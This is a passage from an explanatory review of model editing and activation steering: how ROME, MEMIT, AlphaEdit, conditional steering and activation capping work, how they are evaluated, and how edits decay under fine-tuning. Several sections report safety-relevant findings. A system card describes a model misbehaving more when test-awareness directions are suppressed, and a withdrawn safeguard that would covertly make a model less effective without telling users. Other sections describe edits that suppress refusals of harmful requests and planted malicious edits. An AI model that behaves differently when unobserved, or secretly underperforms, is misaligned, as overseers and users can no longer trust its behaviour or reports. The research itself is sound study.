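Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices matter. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and used six editing methods to correct the ones that Llama 2 7B got wrong, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Under the usual tests, editing methods succeed about 96 percent of the time. When the edited model answered normally and another language model judged the answers, the average success rate was 38.5 percent, with ROME at 58.5 percent and MEMIT at 55.2 percent.

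Four features of the usual tests inflated the scores:

- The test repeats the exact prompt from the edit, without the instructions that real users or applications add.
- The test supplies the correct answer so far at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with the wrong name, the test replaces it with "Horacio" before asking for the next token.
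- The test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer.
- An answer that is partly right earns partial credit.

Cutting off the output made an especially large difference. With the bare prompt, ROME's success rate on Llama 3 8B was 95.4 percent when the test stopped the model at the right length, but 47.8 percent when the model stopped by itself. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times, and another wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

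The tests for side effects also have problems. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) scored an unedited Llama 3 8B on a common test set with two accuracy measures. On about half of the cases, the model scored 0 percent by one measure and 81.2 percent by the other. Since the model was unedited, a low score of this kind can't be evidence of damage from an edit.

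Newer work has started to use stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation one of its core measures because many methods that do well under teacher forcing perform much worse without it.

### Thousands of edits in a row

An organization that writes rules into a model this way would keep adding and correcting them, but ROME and MEMIT work badly under repeated editing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that both methods damaged more and more neighboring facts as edits accumulated, and that some individual ROME edits could disable the model. In Yang and colleagues' test, models given 1,000 edits one at a time with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions correctly. A form of fine-tuning kept between 23 and 53 percent of the edits but destroyed most of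 the unrelated knowledge in the test.

AlphaEdit lasts longer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000.

| Llama 3 8B | New answer preferred | Paraphrases | Neighbors intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 edits | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 edits | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
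| 10,000 edits | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

All these scores compare two answers, so random guessing would give about 50 percent. The three other models in this test also fell to about 50 percent at 5,000 edits. One of them, GPT-J, was back at 97.8 percent after 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan can't explain this recovery, and it may be an error in the evaluation.

How well the method works also depends on the model's design. Edits succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on Qwen 2.5 3B and 45.3 percent on Gemma 2, but had almost no effect on Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block, which probably breaks the assumption that the edit only adds to the model's activations. Even where the success rate was high, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the text-generation code, but fixing it didn't make the edited models coherent, so they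 couldn't tell how much of the incoherence comes from the edits.

Other methods leave the original matrix alone and store edits in a copy. In *REPAIR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that computes how much the copy's output would differ from the original's for the current input, and uses the copy only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Results depend heavily on this gate. In one of their examples, an earlier method of this type failed to give the correct answer, 2006, when asked what year an athletics competition began, but then answered "2006" when asked when a television season would come out. In Yang and colleagues' long test, another such method left all the unrelated answers intact, but only about 2 percent of its edits worked. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that edits can also disappear when someone fine-tunes the model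 later.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME chooses which layer to edit with causal tracing, which estimates where in the network a fact is stored. Causal tracing first adds random noise to the subject's name so that the model can no longer produce the right answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 percent. The method then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Places where most of it returns presumably carry the fact.

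On average, tracing pointed to the middle layers, and ROME's edits also worked best there. The 2022 paper cited this agreement as evidence that the facts are stored in those layers.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers to test whether edits work better at the layers where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, the one ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Many facts seemed to be in layers that ROME and MEMIT never edit, yet the edits worked.

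Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and when they scored paraphrases and neighbors. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

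They attribute this to information accumulating from layer to layer, which lets an edit in one layer override a fact stored in another. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about truthfulness. Its experiments edit attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Among 24 heads picked at random, editing any one of five controlled the behavior as well as editing the larger set of 16. None of the five stood out in tests of how well truthfulness could be read from each head. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor found where the behavior is located.

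Guo and colleagues reply that the problem is with causal tracing, which finds the parts that affect the final answer. These may be parts that merely extract a fact and put it into words. They instead searched for the layers that look the fact up. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained small classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Then they fine-tuned only those layers to change the sport.

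Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these changes were more robust when tested with multiple-choice questions than changes to layers chosen by causal tracing or to the whole network. Training the layers chosen by tracing often worked no better than training the whole network, which supports Hase and colleagues' doubts. The changes came from gradient descent, so the result doesn't show that a rank-one edit in the same layers would be equally robust.

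Both findings can be true. An edit at any of many places in the network can change the answer to one prompt. Most safety rules also need the old answer to be hard to recover, and that seems to depend on whether the edit changes the lookup or only overrides its result. In practice, people often edit networks without interpreting them first. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, chose which layers to edit by trying them on validation images. In an additive model, by contrast, the curve a person reads is made of the same numbers that produce the score.

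### Edits aimed at safety

The iPod edit is a small success of this kind because it removed a known way to fool a model and did little damage. It targeted a single printed word, but behavior such as writing insults or giving dangerous advice has no single key. To change such behavior, an editor has to choose examples, as FORGE does with toxic prompts, and hope that the change generalizes.

*CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other methods to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL and, on a smaller scale, Llama 2 7B. ROME's key comes from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. Such an edit attaches a new verdict to one described action without inserting the principle behind it, so the model may well keep its old verdict on a similar action described in different words.

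Guo and colleagues point out that attempts to remove harmful knowledge from a model may leave it in place. They cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the original answers from the internal activations of edited models, and other work in which training stopped a model from producing toxic text but its internal representations of toxicity remained.

Edits unrelated to safety can also damage it. Suresh and Hariharan tested their edited models on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B began with the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits to ordinary facts, then its score dropped sharply. By the end the model had also lost most of its reading comprehension, so the drop looks like part of a general breakdown. Still, a developer who checks only the edited facts and their neighbors would not notice it.

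### Networks built to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that people can read it from the start. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero and each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given small task didn't need. One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the matching single or double quotation mark. The parts that remained for this task were few enough to follow. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

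The edits in this work are mainly deletions that test the explanation. The few parts left after these deletions could do the task alone, and deleting those parts from the full model ruined its performance. Reading another circuit, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested, also allowed the researchers to predict inputs that would fool the model. Nobody has yet used such a circuit to enforce a safety rule in a capable model. Sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and the largest readable ones are still small.

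Concept-bottleneck language models pass their calculations through a layer in which each neuron stands for a named concept, such as a topic or a negative tone. A person can overwrite a neuron's value while the model runs, or permanently delete the concept's weights. Researchers have used these edits to control the topic and tone of generated text, and to make a review classifier ignore a chosen concept.

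The score of a possible next token in such a model has roughly the form

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + u(x)

where each c is the strength of a named concept, each w is its weight, and u(x) comes from additional neurons without names. Language is too varied for any list of concepts to cover, so the model needs these neurons to write fluently. Setting w₁ to zero guarantees that the first named neuron no longer affects the score. But if u(x) has learned the same concept, the model can still act on it, just as a pneumonia model without an asthma term can still pick up the pattern from wheezing. Developers can train the unnamed neurons to carry as little information about the named concepts as possible, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

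## How well do steering vectors enforce a behavior?

A steering vector makes a behavior more or less likely but doesn't guarantee it on any particular input. The vector is a direction that researchers find in an ordinary network after training, unlike the neurons of a concept-bottleneck model, which have names from the start. Steering suits behaviors such as brevity, which have no single key that an editor could overwrite.

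### Finding the direction

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which holds thousands of numbers for each token. Researchers usually steer this stream. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, looked for a brevity direction by running models on prompts that invite long answers, such as "Explain the stock market", with and without a request for a very brief summary. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and calculated, for each layer,

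v = (mean activation with the request) − (mean activation without it)

d = v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, so d always has length 1.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two prompts with the request give (4, 3) and (6, 5), and the same prompts without it give (1, 1) and (3, −1). The means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so v is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and d is (0.6, 0.8).

Both sets contain the same questions, so the subtraction cancels their subject matter. But d also includes any other difference that comes with the request, such as summarizing a subject instead of explaining it.

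### Adding, amplifying and projecting out

The amount of d in an activation h is dᵀh, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For h = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Software can change this amount in several ways:

| Operation | Formula | Result for h = (2, 1) | Amount of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant offset, with α = 2 | h + αd | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |
| Amplify, with a = 0.5 | h + a·d(dᵀh) | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
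| Project out | h − d(dᵀh) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The offset is the same for every input, whereas amplification multiplies the amount of brevity already in the activation by 1 + a, so it can't add brevity to an activation that has none. If the amount is −1 and a = 0.5, amplification changes it to −1.5, which pushes the model away from brevity.

### Why a matrix can hold some of these edits

A layer's last step multiplies a list of numbers z by a matrix W and adds the result, Wz, to the residual stream. Amplifying d in that result gives

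Wz + a·d(dᵀWz) = (W + a·ddᵀW)z

The bracket doesn't contain z, so an editor can calculate it once and store it in place of W. With this method, called embedded steering, nothing has to be added while the model runs. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let z be (1, 1), so that Wz is (2, 1) as before. With a = 0.5, the new matrix has the rows (2.36, 0.24) and (0.48, 1.32) and turns z into (2.6, 1.8), the amplified result in the table. Setting a to −1 removes the component along d from the output.

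A constant offset can't be built into the matrix W. The change Δ to W would have to satisfy Δz = αd for every z, but doubling z always doubles Δz. If αd is (1.2, 1.6), for example, a Δ that turns (1, 1) into that offset turns (2, 2) into (2.4, 3.2), which is twice as large. A bias could hold the offset, which is why Uddin and colleagues can define steering as a change to a layer's biases. Many language models have no biases at this point in the network, so someone would have to add them or apply the vector at run time.

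Projection can guarantee that the residual stream contains none of d for any input. Like the deletion of every asthma term, this holds by construction, provided that the editor projects d out of every matrix that writes to the stream and no bias adds it back. The guarantee covers only activations, so the model may still give brief answers if other directions carry the same information, just as wheezing can serve as a proxy for asthma.

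### Shorter answers, but no limit on length

Glass and colleagues embedded brevity amplification in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Amplifying every layer equally produced degenerate text in early trials, so they had a program try 200 combinations of settings for each model. The program searched for settings that gave short answers and changed the model's predictions little on 100 harmless prompts. They then chose the combination that changed those predictions least among the best ones that shortened answers by more than 35 percent.

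The test used 300 prompts that invite long answers, each followed by a request to be brief. The edit cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and the reduction in individual models ranged from 35 to 50 percent. The test doesn't measure whether the edit shortens answers when nobody has asked for brevity.

Suppose the rule is that no answer may exceed 60 tokens. An average of 60.7 tokens means that at least one answer broke it. A steering vector has a direction and a strength, but neither specifies a rule or the inputs it must hold for, so there is nothing to guarantee. A program that stops the model after 60 tokens enforces the rule for every prompt, although it may cut an answer off mid-sentence. The two work well together because steering makes cutoffs less likely.

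### Steering only when a condition holds

Many rules should apply only to some prompts, such as "if the user asks for a definition, answer briefly". *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a method for this called CAST. It needs a second direction, c, which represents the condition. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, the program compares c with the current activation:

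if cos(h, c) > θ, add αd; otherwise, leave h alone

The cosine is 1 if h and c point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The editor sets the threshold θ. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the program can add the behavior vector at every later step of the answer.

This is the closest steering comes to an if–then rule. The line about divers in the Seaquest program has the same form, but its condition is an exact fact about the game, and the program always returns the stated action. In CAST, the activation is only evidence of whether the condition holds. Suppose c is (1, 0) and θ is 0.7. If a request for a definition produces the activation (4, 3), its cosine with c is 0.8, so CAST steers. If a rewording of the same request produces (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and CAST does nothing.

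The program is certain to add αd whenever the cosine exceeds θ. But nobody can list the prompts for which this happens, and adding αd doesn't determine what the model will write. The 2024 paper warns that refusals can be inconsistent even when the condition is correctly detected, because the refusal vector is imperfect. It also describes the method as highly sensitive to the threshold, the layer where the similarity is checked, and whether high or low similarity triggers the steering.

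Conditions can also determine whether the vector is added or subtracted. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), the program bases this choice on an estimate, made from the activations, of whether an argument is logically valid. A variant of CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. *GAPS* (2026) makes the choice separately for each number in the activation at every step of the answer.

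*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) adds a check of the result. If a classifier decides that a prompt is about shutting the model down, the program tries up to five steering strengths and picks the smallest that changes the response enough. This check resembles the one in FORGE, which keeps a weight edit only after rerunning the model. The check makes the outcome more dependable for a given prompt, as long as the classifier recognizes the prompt and one of the five strengths works.

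### A floor under an activation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a condition that depends on the steering direction itself. Their direction points from characters a model can play, such as a ghost or a pirate, toward its usual role as a helpful assistant. They call the method activation capping, although it sets a minimum, τ:

h ← h − d · min(dᵀh − τ, 0)

In the brevity example with τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) contains only 2 units of d, so the formula adds one unit and gives (2.6, 1.8). An activation that already contains 4 units is left unchanged. The edited activation therefore contains at least τ units of d for every input. This is another exact guarantee about an activation, and tests are again needed to measure how far it carries over to behavior.

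The team applied the floor to eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model another character. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60 percent without a loss on four tests of general ability. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the team work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary. The team chose the layers and the floor based on results from these same tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. At least 40 percent of the harmful responses remained, so the method does not guarantee that a model will follow a rule against them.

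The method probably also shifts many ordinary answers a little, because the floor that worked best was close to the average for the assistant's normal responses. Anthropic, however, describes the method as a minor intervention that leaves most behavior unchanged.

The floor also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the assistant direction for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The cosine between the English direction and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate runs in English. The model's average activation for ordinary answers was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and generally furthest below in languages with little text on the web. A developer who calibrates and tests the floor only in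 English would therefore alter ordinary answers in the other languages without noticing.

Yoo and colleagues also tried plain steering toward the assistant on harmful requests in nine languages, each paired with a role-playing prompt. The share of answers that gave clear and useful help fell from 51.1 to 22.9 percent, a large drop, but nearly a quarter of the requests still succeeded.

### Why a vector fails on some inputs

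Steering can work on average but do nothing or backfire on some inputs. Braun (2026) examined this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The size of the effect varied from question to question, and steering was unreliable for many behaviors. Earlier work had found that steering sometimes pushes the model toward the opposite answer.

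Braun found that a vector is likely to be more reliable when the training pairs change the activation in similar directions and when the two sets of activations separate cleanly along d. In the brevity example, the request changes the first prompt's activation by (3, 2) and the second's by (3, 6). Both changes point roughly the same way as d, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.98. Changes of (9, 9) and (−3, −1) would have the same average, (3, 4), and so give the same d. But (−3, −1) points away from d, so adding d may well make the model less brief on prompts of that kind.

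An editor can run these checks with little compute before steering anything. If a vector fails them, the behavior probably doesn't correspond to a single direction. Rewording the training prompts doesn't seem to solve this. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, which produced different directions that worked about equally well.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to get brief answers is to ask for them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that two Gemma 2 models had to work into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

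score = 3 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃)

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Steering with a direction learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Steering with a difference of means | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, ideally with one meaning each. The steering methods performed poorly even though the team tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. The prompting score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the difference-of-means score stayed at 0.24.

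Stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well with every method. In earlier layers, it also stopped helping with the concept itself beyond a certain point. (Uddin and colleagues proved for small networks that a larger dose can bring back a skill that a smaller one removed.)

The difference of means did much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Its AUC for detecting whether a text contains a concept was 0.942, slightly higher than the 0.929 for asking a language model. This is encouraging for conditional steering, because the condition only has to be detected. The behavior vector is probably the weaker part, because it has to produce the behavior.

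*AxBench* may underestimate some methods. Many of its concepts are particular words or topics, which a prompt can name, and its models are small. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labeled examples to select and name sparse autoencoder directions, and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. So the choice of direction accounts for much of the sparse autoencoders' poor result in *AxBench*. Prompting and fine-tuning don't guarantee anything either, but someone who proposes steering for a safety rule should show that it beats a well-written prompt.

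### Effects on refusals

A steering vector meant for one behavior can also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. If the unit vector r represents refusal, adding the steering vector αd to an activation changes its component along r by α(rᵀd), which is zero only if d and r are perpendicular.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits that aren't explicitly about refusal. Some of the vectors made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and others made them less willing. A trait's meaning was a poor guide to which effect its vector would have. In one test setting, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest.

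Removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction reduced its effect on refusals, but this can also weaken the vector. Suppose the vector for shorter answers is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the refusal direction is r = (0, −1). Adding d lowers the amount of r by 0.8, because rᵀd = −0.8. Projecting r out of d leaves (0.6, 0), which doesn't affect r. But this new vector adds only 0.36 units of d, compared with 1 for the original, so the answers would probably shorten much less.

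An editor who measures only the intended behavior won't notice such a change. Glass and colleagues limited the side effects of their brevity edit by comparing predictions on harmless prompts, which doesn't test whether a model still refuses harmful ones. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors derived from fine-tuning on a narrow task can also cause bad behavior on unrelated tasks. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), traditional steering methods make text less coherent and disturb unrelated behaviors.

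### Anthropic's tests and a withdrawn safeguard

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes steering mainly as a way to test the model. The researchers were concerned that Mythos 5 might behave well in safety tests because it recognizes them as tests. In 200 simulated scenarios, they suppressed each of three directions related to being tested or watched, at a strength too low to damage the model's output.

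One of these directions was derived from descriptions of agents that behave differently when unobserved. Suppressing it made the model misbehave more and mention less often that it was being tested. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers also suppressed five irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. This affected misbehavior by a comparable or smaller amount, so part of the main result may come from disturbing the model in any way. Anthropic adds that a direction can mix several concepts. For example, the one that contrasts a test with a conversation may also make the model friendlier.

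Anyone who steers a model for safety could use the same control, a random vector of equal length. If the random vector changes the behavior about as much as the chosen one, the improvement is weak evidence that the chosen direction represents the rule.

The first version of the system card also named steering vectors as a safeguard for requests for help building frontier language models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at these tasks without telling the user, through methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers protested, and Anthropic replaced the safeguard within two days of publishing the system card.

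Under the new version, a classifier flags such requests. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers them instead, and the user sees which model answered. The classifier can still miss a request, but anyone with the logs can check whether another model answered each request it flagged. "Be less effective" can't be checked case by case, because it sets no limit that a single answer could break.

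## Do edits to neural networks survive further training?

Further training weakens many edits to neural networks, with losses ranging from almost nothing to nearly everything. This matters because companies routinely fine-tune language models for new tasks, often without knowing about earlier edits. An edit can also stop working while the weights it changed stay almost the same, so finding the edit in the weights doesn't show that the rule still holds.

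### What fine-tuning does to edited facts

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, inserted 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into language models, fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense questions, and then tested the facts again. The team's 2026 version, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, covers 254 combinations of model, editing method, fine-tuning method and dataset. The editing methods were MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that other facts barely use. Fine-tuning either changed all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. (A variant of LoRA gave similar results in most cases.)

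After AlphaEdit inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 2 7B, the new answer was the model's most likely one for 93.23 percent of them. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced this success rate to 50.45 percent, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 24.36 percent. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate for 1,000 facts inserted with MEMIT only from 99.10 to 98.74 percent.

The relative loss is

(success before − success after) / success before

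which is 46 percent for AlphaEdit, Llama 2 and LoRA. Averaged over the three numbers of facts, the losses are:

| Model | Editing method | Loss after LoRA | Loss after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 19% | 3% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 46% | −2% (a gain) |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 43% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 7% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 43% | 74% |

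MEMIT's edits usually survived fine-tuning better than AlphaEdit's. The difference was greatest in GPT-2 XL, where full fine-tuning removed about three quarters of AlphaEdit's success and none of MEMIT's. MEMIT's 7 percent loss in Llama 2 is less impressive, because only about half of its edits had worked before fine-tuning when 1,000 or more were made.

The results for full fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because the models also learned less from it. Without edits, Llama 2 averaged 80 percent on the eight commonsense tests after LoRA and 55 percent after full fine-tuning, and GPT-J averaged 64 and 37 percent. The last two columns therefore don't compare equal amounts of learning, and some of the loss in Llama 2 may come from general damage to the model.

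The results for LoRA are striking because LoRA doesn't touch the edited weights. If W is an edited matrix, the fine-tuned model uses

W + BA

where B and A are small matrices that training has added. Anyone who removes BA gets the edited model back with all its edits. So half of the new facts in Llama 2 stopped coming out although every number the editor had written was still in place.

### Edited facts and ordinary facts

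Fine-tuning can make a model forget ordinary facts as well as edited ones, so Wen and Zhang (2025) compared the two in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They inserted 50 false facts, mostly one at a time into a fresh copy of the model, and tracked 100 facts the model had learned in its original training. They also removed every text containing keywords from the tested facts from the fine-tuning data, so the data could not contradict or support an edit.

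In one case, researchers used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Microsoft", then fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text.

| Passes through the training data | Probability of "Apple" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% |
| 0.4 | 29.7% |
| 0.8 | 12.6% |
| 1.2 | 4.9% |

After 1.6 passes, "Apple" was no longer among the three most likely answers, and "Microsoft" had not returned. The most likely answers were now "Intel" and "Nokia", although both are false and nobody had trained the model to give them.

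The other edits followed the same pattern on average. The new answer quickly became less likely, other answers of the same type became more likely, and the original answer stayed rare. In a similar example from Cheng and colleagues, an edit changed the model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. An editor who tests only whether the old behavior has returned could therefore miss that the new behavior has been lost.

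A high probability right after an edit does not indicate that the edit will last. The edited answers started with an average probability above 99 percent and the ordinary facts with around 60 percent, yet the ordinary facts survived further training better. Wen and Zhang suspect this is because an ordinary fact appears in many wordings during training and is stored across many layers. An edit typically uses one wording and changes one or a few layers.

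They repeated the test on Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning it on questions and answers. All edits had worked at first.

| Editing method | Edited facts that remained | Ordinary facts that remained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN trains a second network to compute the weight changes. All of its edits were intact before the later fine-tuning, which removed some of them but hardly affected ordinary facts. The shares of edits and ordinary facts that remained afterward were similar because the editing itself had already cut the share of ordinary facts from 100 to about 80 percent.

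### Does it help to leave the edited layers alone?

Wen and Zhang found that edits survive further training better when the edited layer is frozen. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers after a certain point. The later that point was, the more edits survived, and when they trained only the layers after layer 40, the edited facts lasted as well as ordinary ones. In another test, they edited layer 10 and trained only five consecutive layers at a time. The edits degraded most when those five layers were centered on layer 10.

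Cheng and colleagues inserted facts into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all layers. Their explanation is that training has to change each layer more when fewer layers are available, which disrupts an edit spread over several layers.

However, this result probably comes from an error in the paper. The success rates it gives for training all layers of Llama 2 are identical to those in its main results for GPT-2 XL. The main results for Llama 2 are much lower:

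| Layers trained after the edit | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All, as printed in the comparison | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All, from the main results for Llama 2 | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Only the other layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |

In the Llama 2 figures, training only the unedited layers preserves the most edits, which agrees with Wen and Zhang. This holds whichever of the paper's fine-tuning methods the comparison used. The 2025 version of the paper gives opposite conclusions in its abstract and introduction.

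The two studies still differ in how much freezing helps. In GPT-2 XL, freezing could make edited facts survive as well as ordinary ones, whereas Llama 2 lost more than a quarter of its edits even when the edited layers were frozen. One likely reason is the position of the trained layers. Training only the layers after the edit leaves the edited layer's input (its key) and output unchanged, but training earlier layers as well changes the key.

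For example, the edited two-by-two matrix from the section on rewriting rules had the rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6) and turned the key (1, 1) into exactly (1, 3). Suppose further training changes an earlier layer, so that the same sentence produces the key (1, 0.8) instead. The matrix then returns (1, 2.48). It still turns (1, 1) into (1, 3), as guaranteed, but the sentence no longer produces that key.

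Other differences between the studies could also matter. Wen and Zhang inserted a single fact for these tests and filtered the training data, while Cheng and colleagues inserted at least 100 facts across several layers and did not filter theirs.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at removing edits, because somebody could plant a false or harmful one in a model that others then build on. Training only the edited layers, a natural way to attempt this, left 66 percent of the edits in place when 100 facts had been edited. It also brought Llama 2 to only 65 percent on the commonsense tests, compared with 81 percent from training the other layers instead. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably remove a malicious edit or preserve a useful one.

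### Steering that stays in the weights but stops working

Glass and colleagues asked whether embedded steering survives ordinary fine-tuning. They separately built two edits into each of their five models, the brevity edit and one that suppressed refusals of harmful requests. A safety-minded developer would want the reverse of the second edit, but refusals are easy to count, and how this edit wears off is also informative about edits that add a safeguard.

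Each edited model then received one of two kinds of further training. Either kind changed all the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model for 1,024 steps on example answers from OpenOrca, a large general collection. Reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps, in which the model answered prompts from an Anthropic dataset and a second model scored its answers.

| Average of five models | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
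|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answer when asked to be brief | 107.8 tokens | 60.7 tokens | 68.6 tokens | 59.4 tokens |

For each model, the share of the edit's effect that training undid is

(rate after training − rate after the edit) / (rate before the edit − rate after the edit)

Llama 3.1 8B refused 96 percent of harmful requests before the edit, 1 percent after it, and 51 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restored 50 of the 95 percentage points lost, which undid 53 percent of the edit's effect. Across the five models, supervised fine-tuning undid an average of 69 percent of the effect, compared with 2 percent for reinforcement learning.

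The two setups used different data and settings, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning disturbs edits less. About 0.1 percent of the answers in OpenOrca are refusals, and each directly trains the model to refuse. The prompts for reinforcement learning included a similar share of harmful requests, but the model saw no refusals to copy and only received a low score when it complied. A model that hardly ever refuses also produces few refusals to reward, which may be why so little changed.

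The brevity edit lasted better on average, perhaps because neither dataset contained many examples that contradict it. Supervised fine-tuning undid an average of 27 percent of its effect. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen 3 14B lost 71 percent of it (only about ten tokens, since its answers were short to begin with), and SOLAR 10.7B lost all of it. After reinforcement learning, models without the edit still wrote 95.9 tokens on average, so the short answers in the last column come from the edit.

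### Measuring how much of the edit remains

The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that training reversed the edit. To check this, let E be the change that the edit made to the weights and U the change that later training made. The share of the edit that training reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

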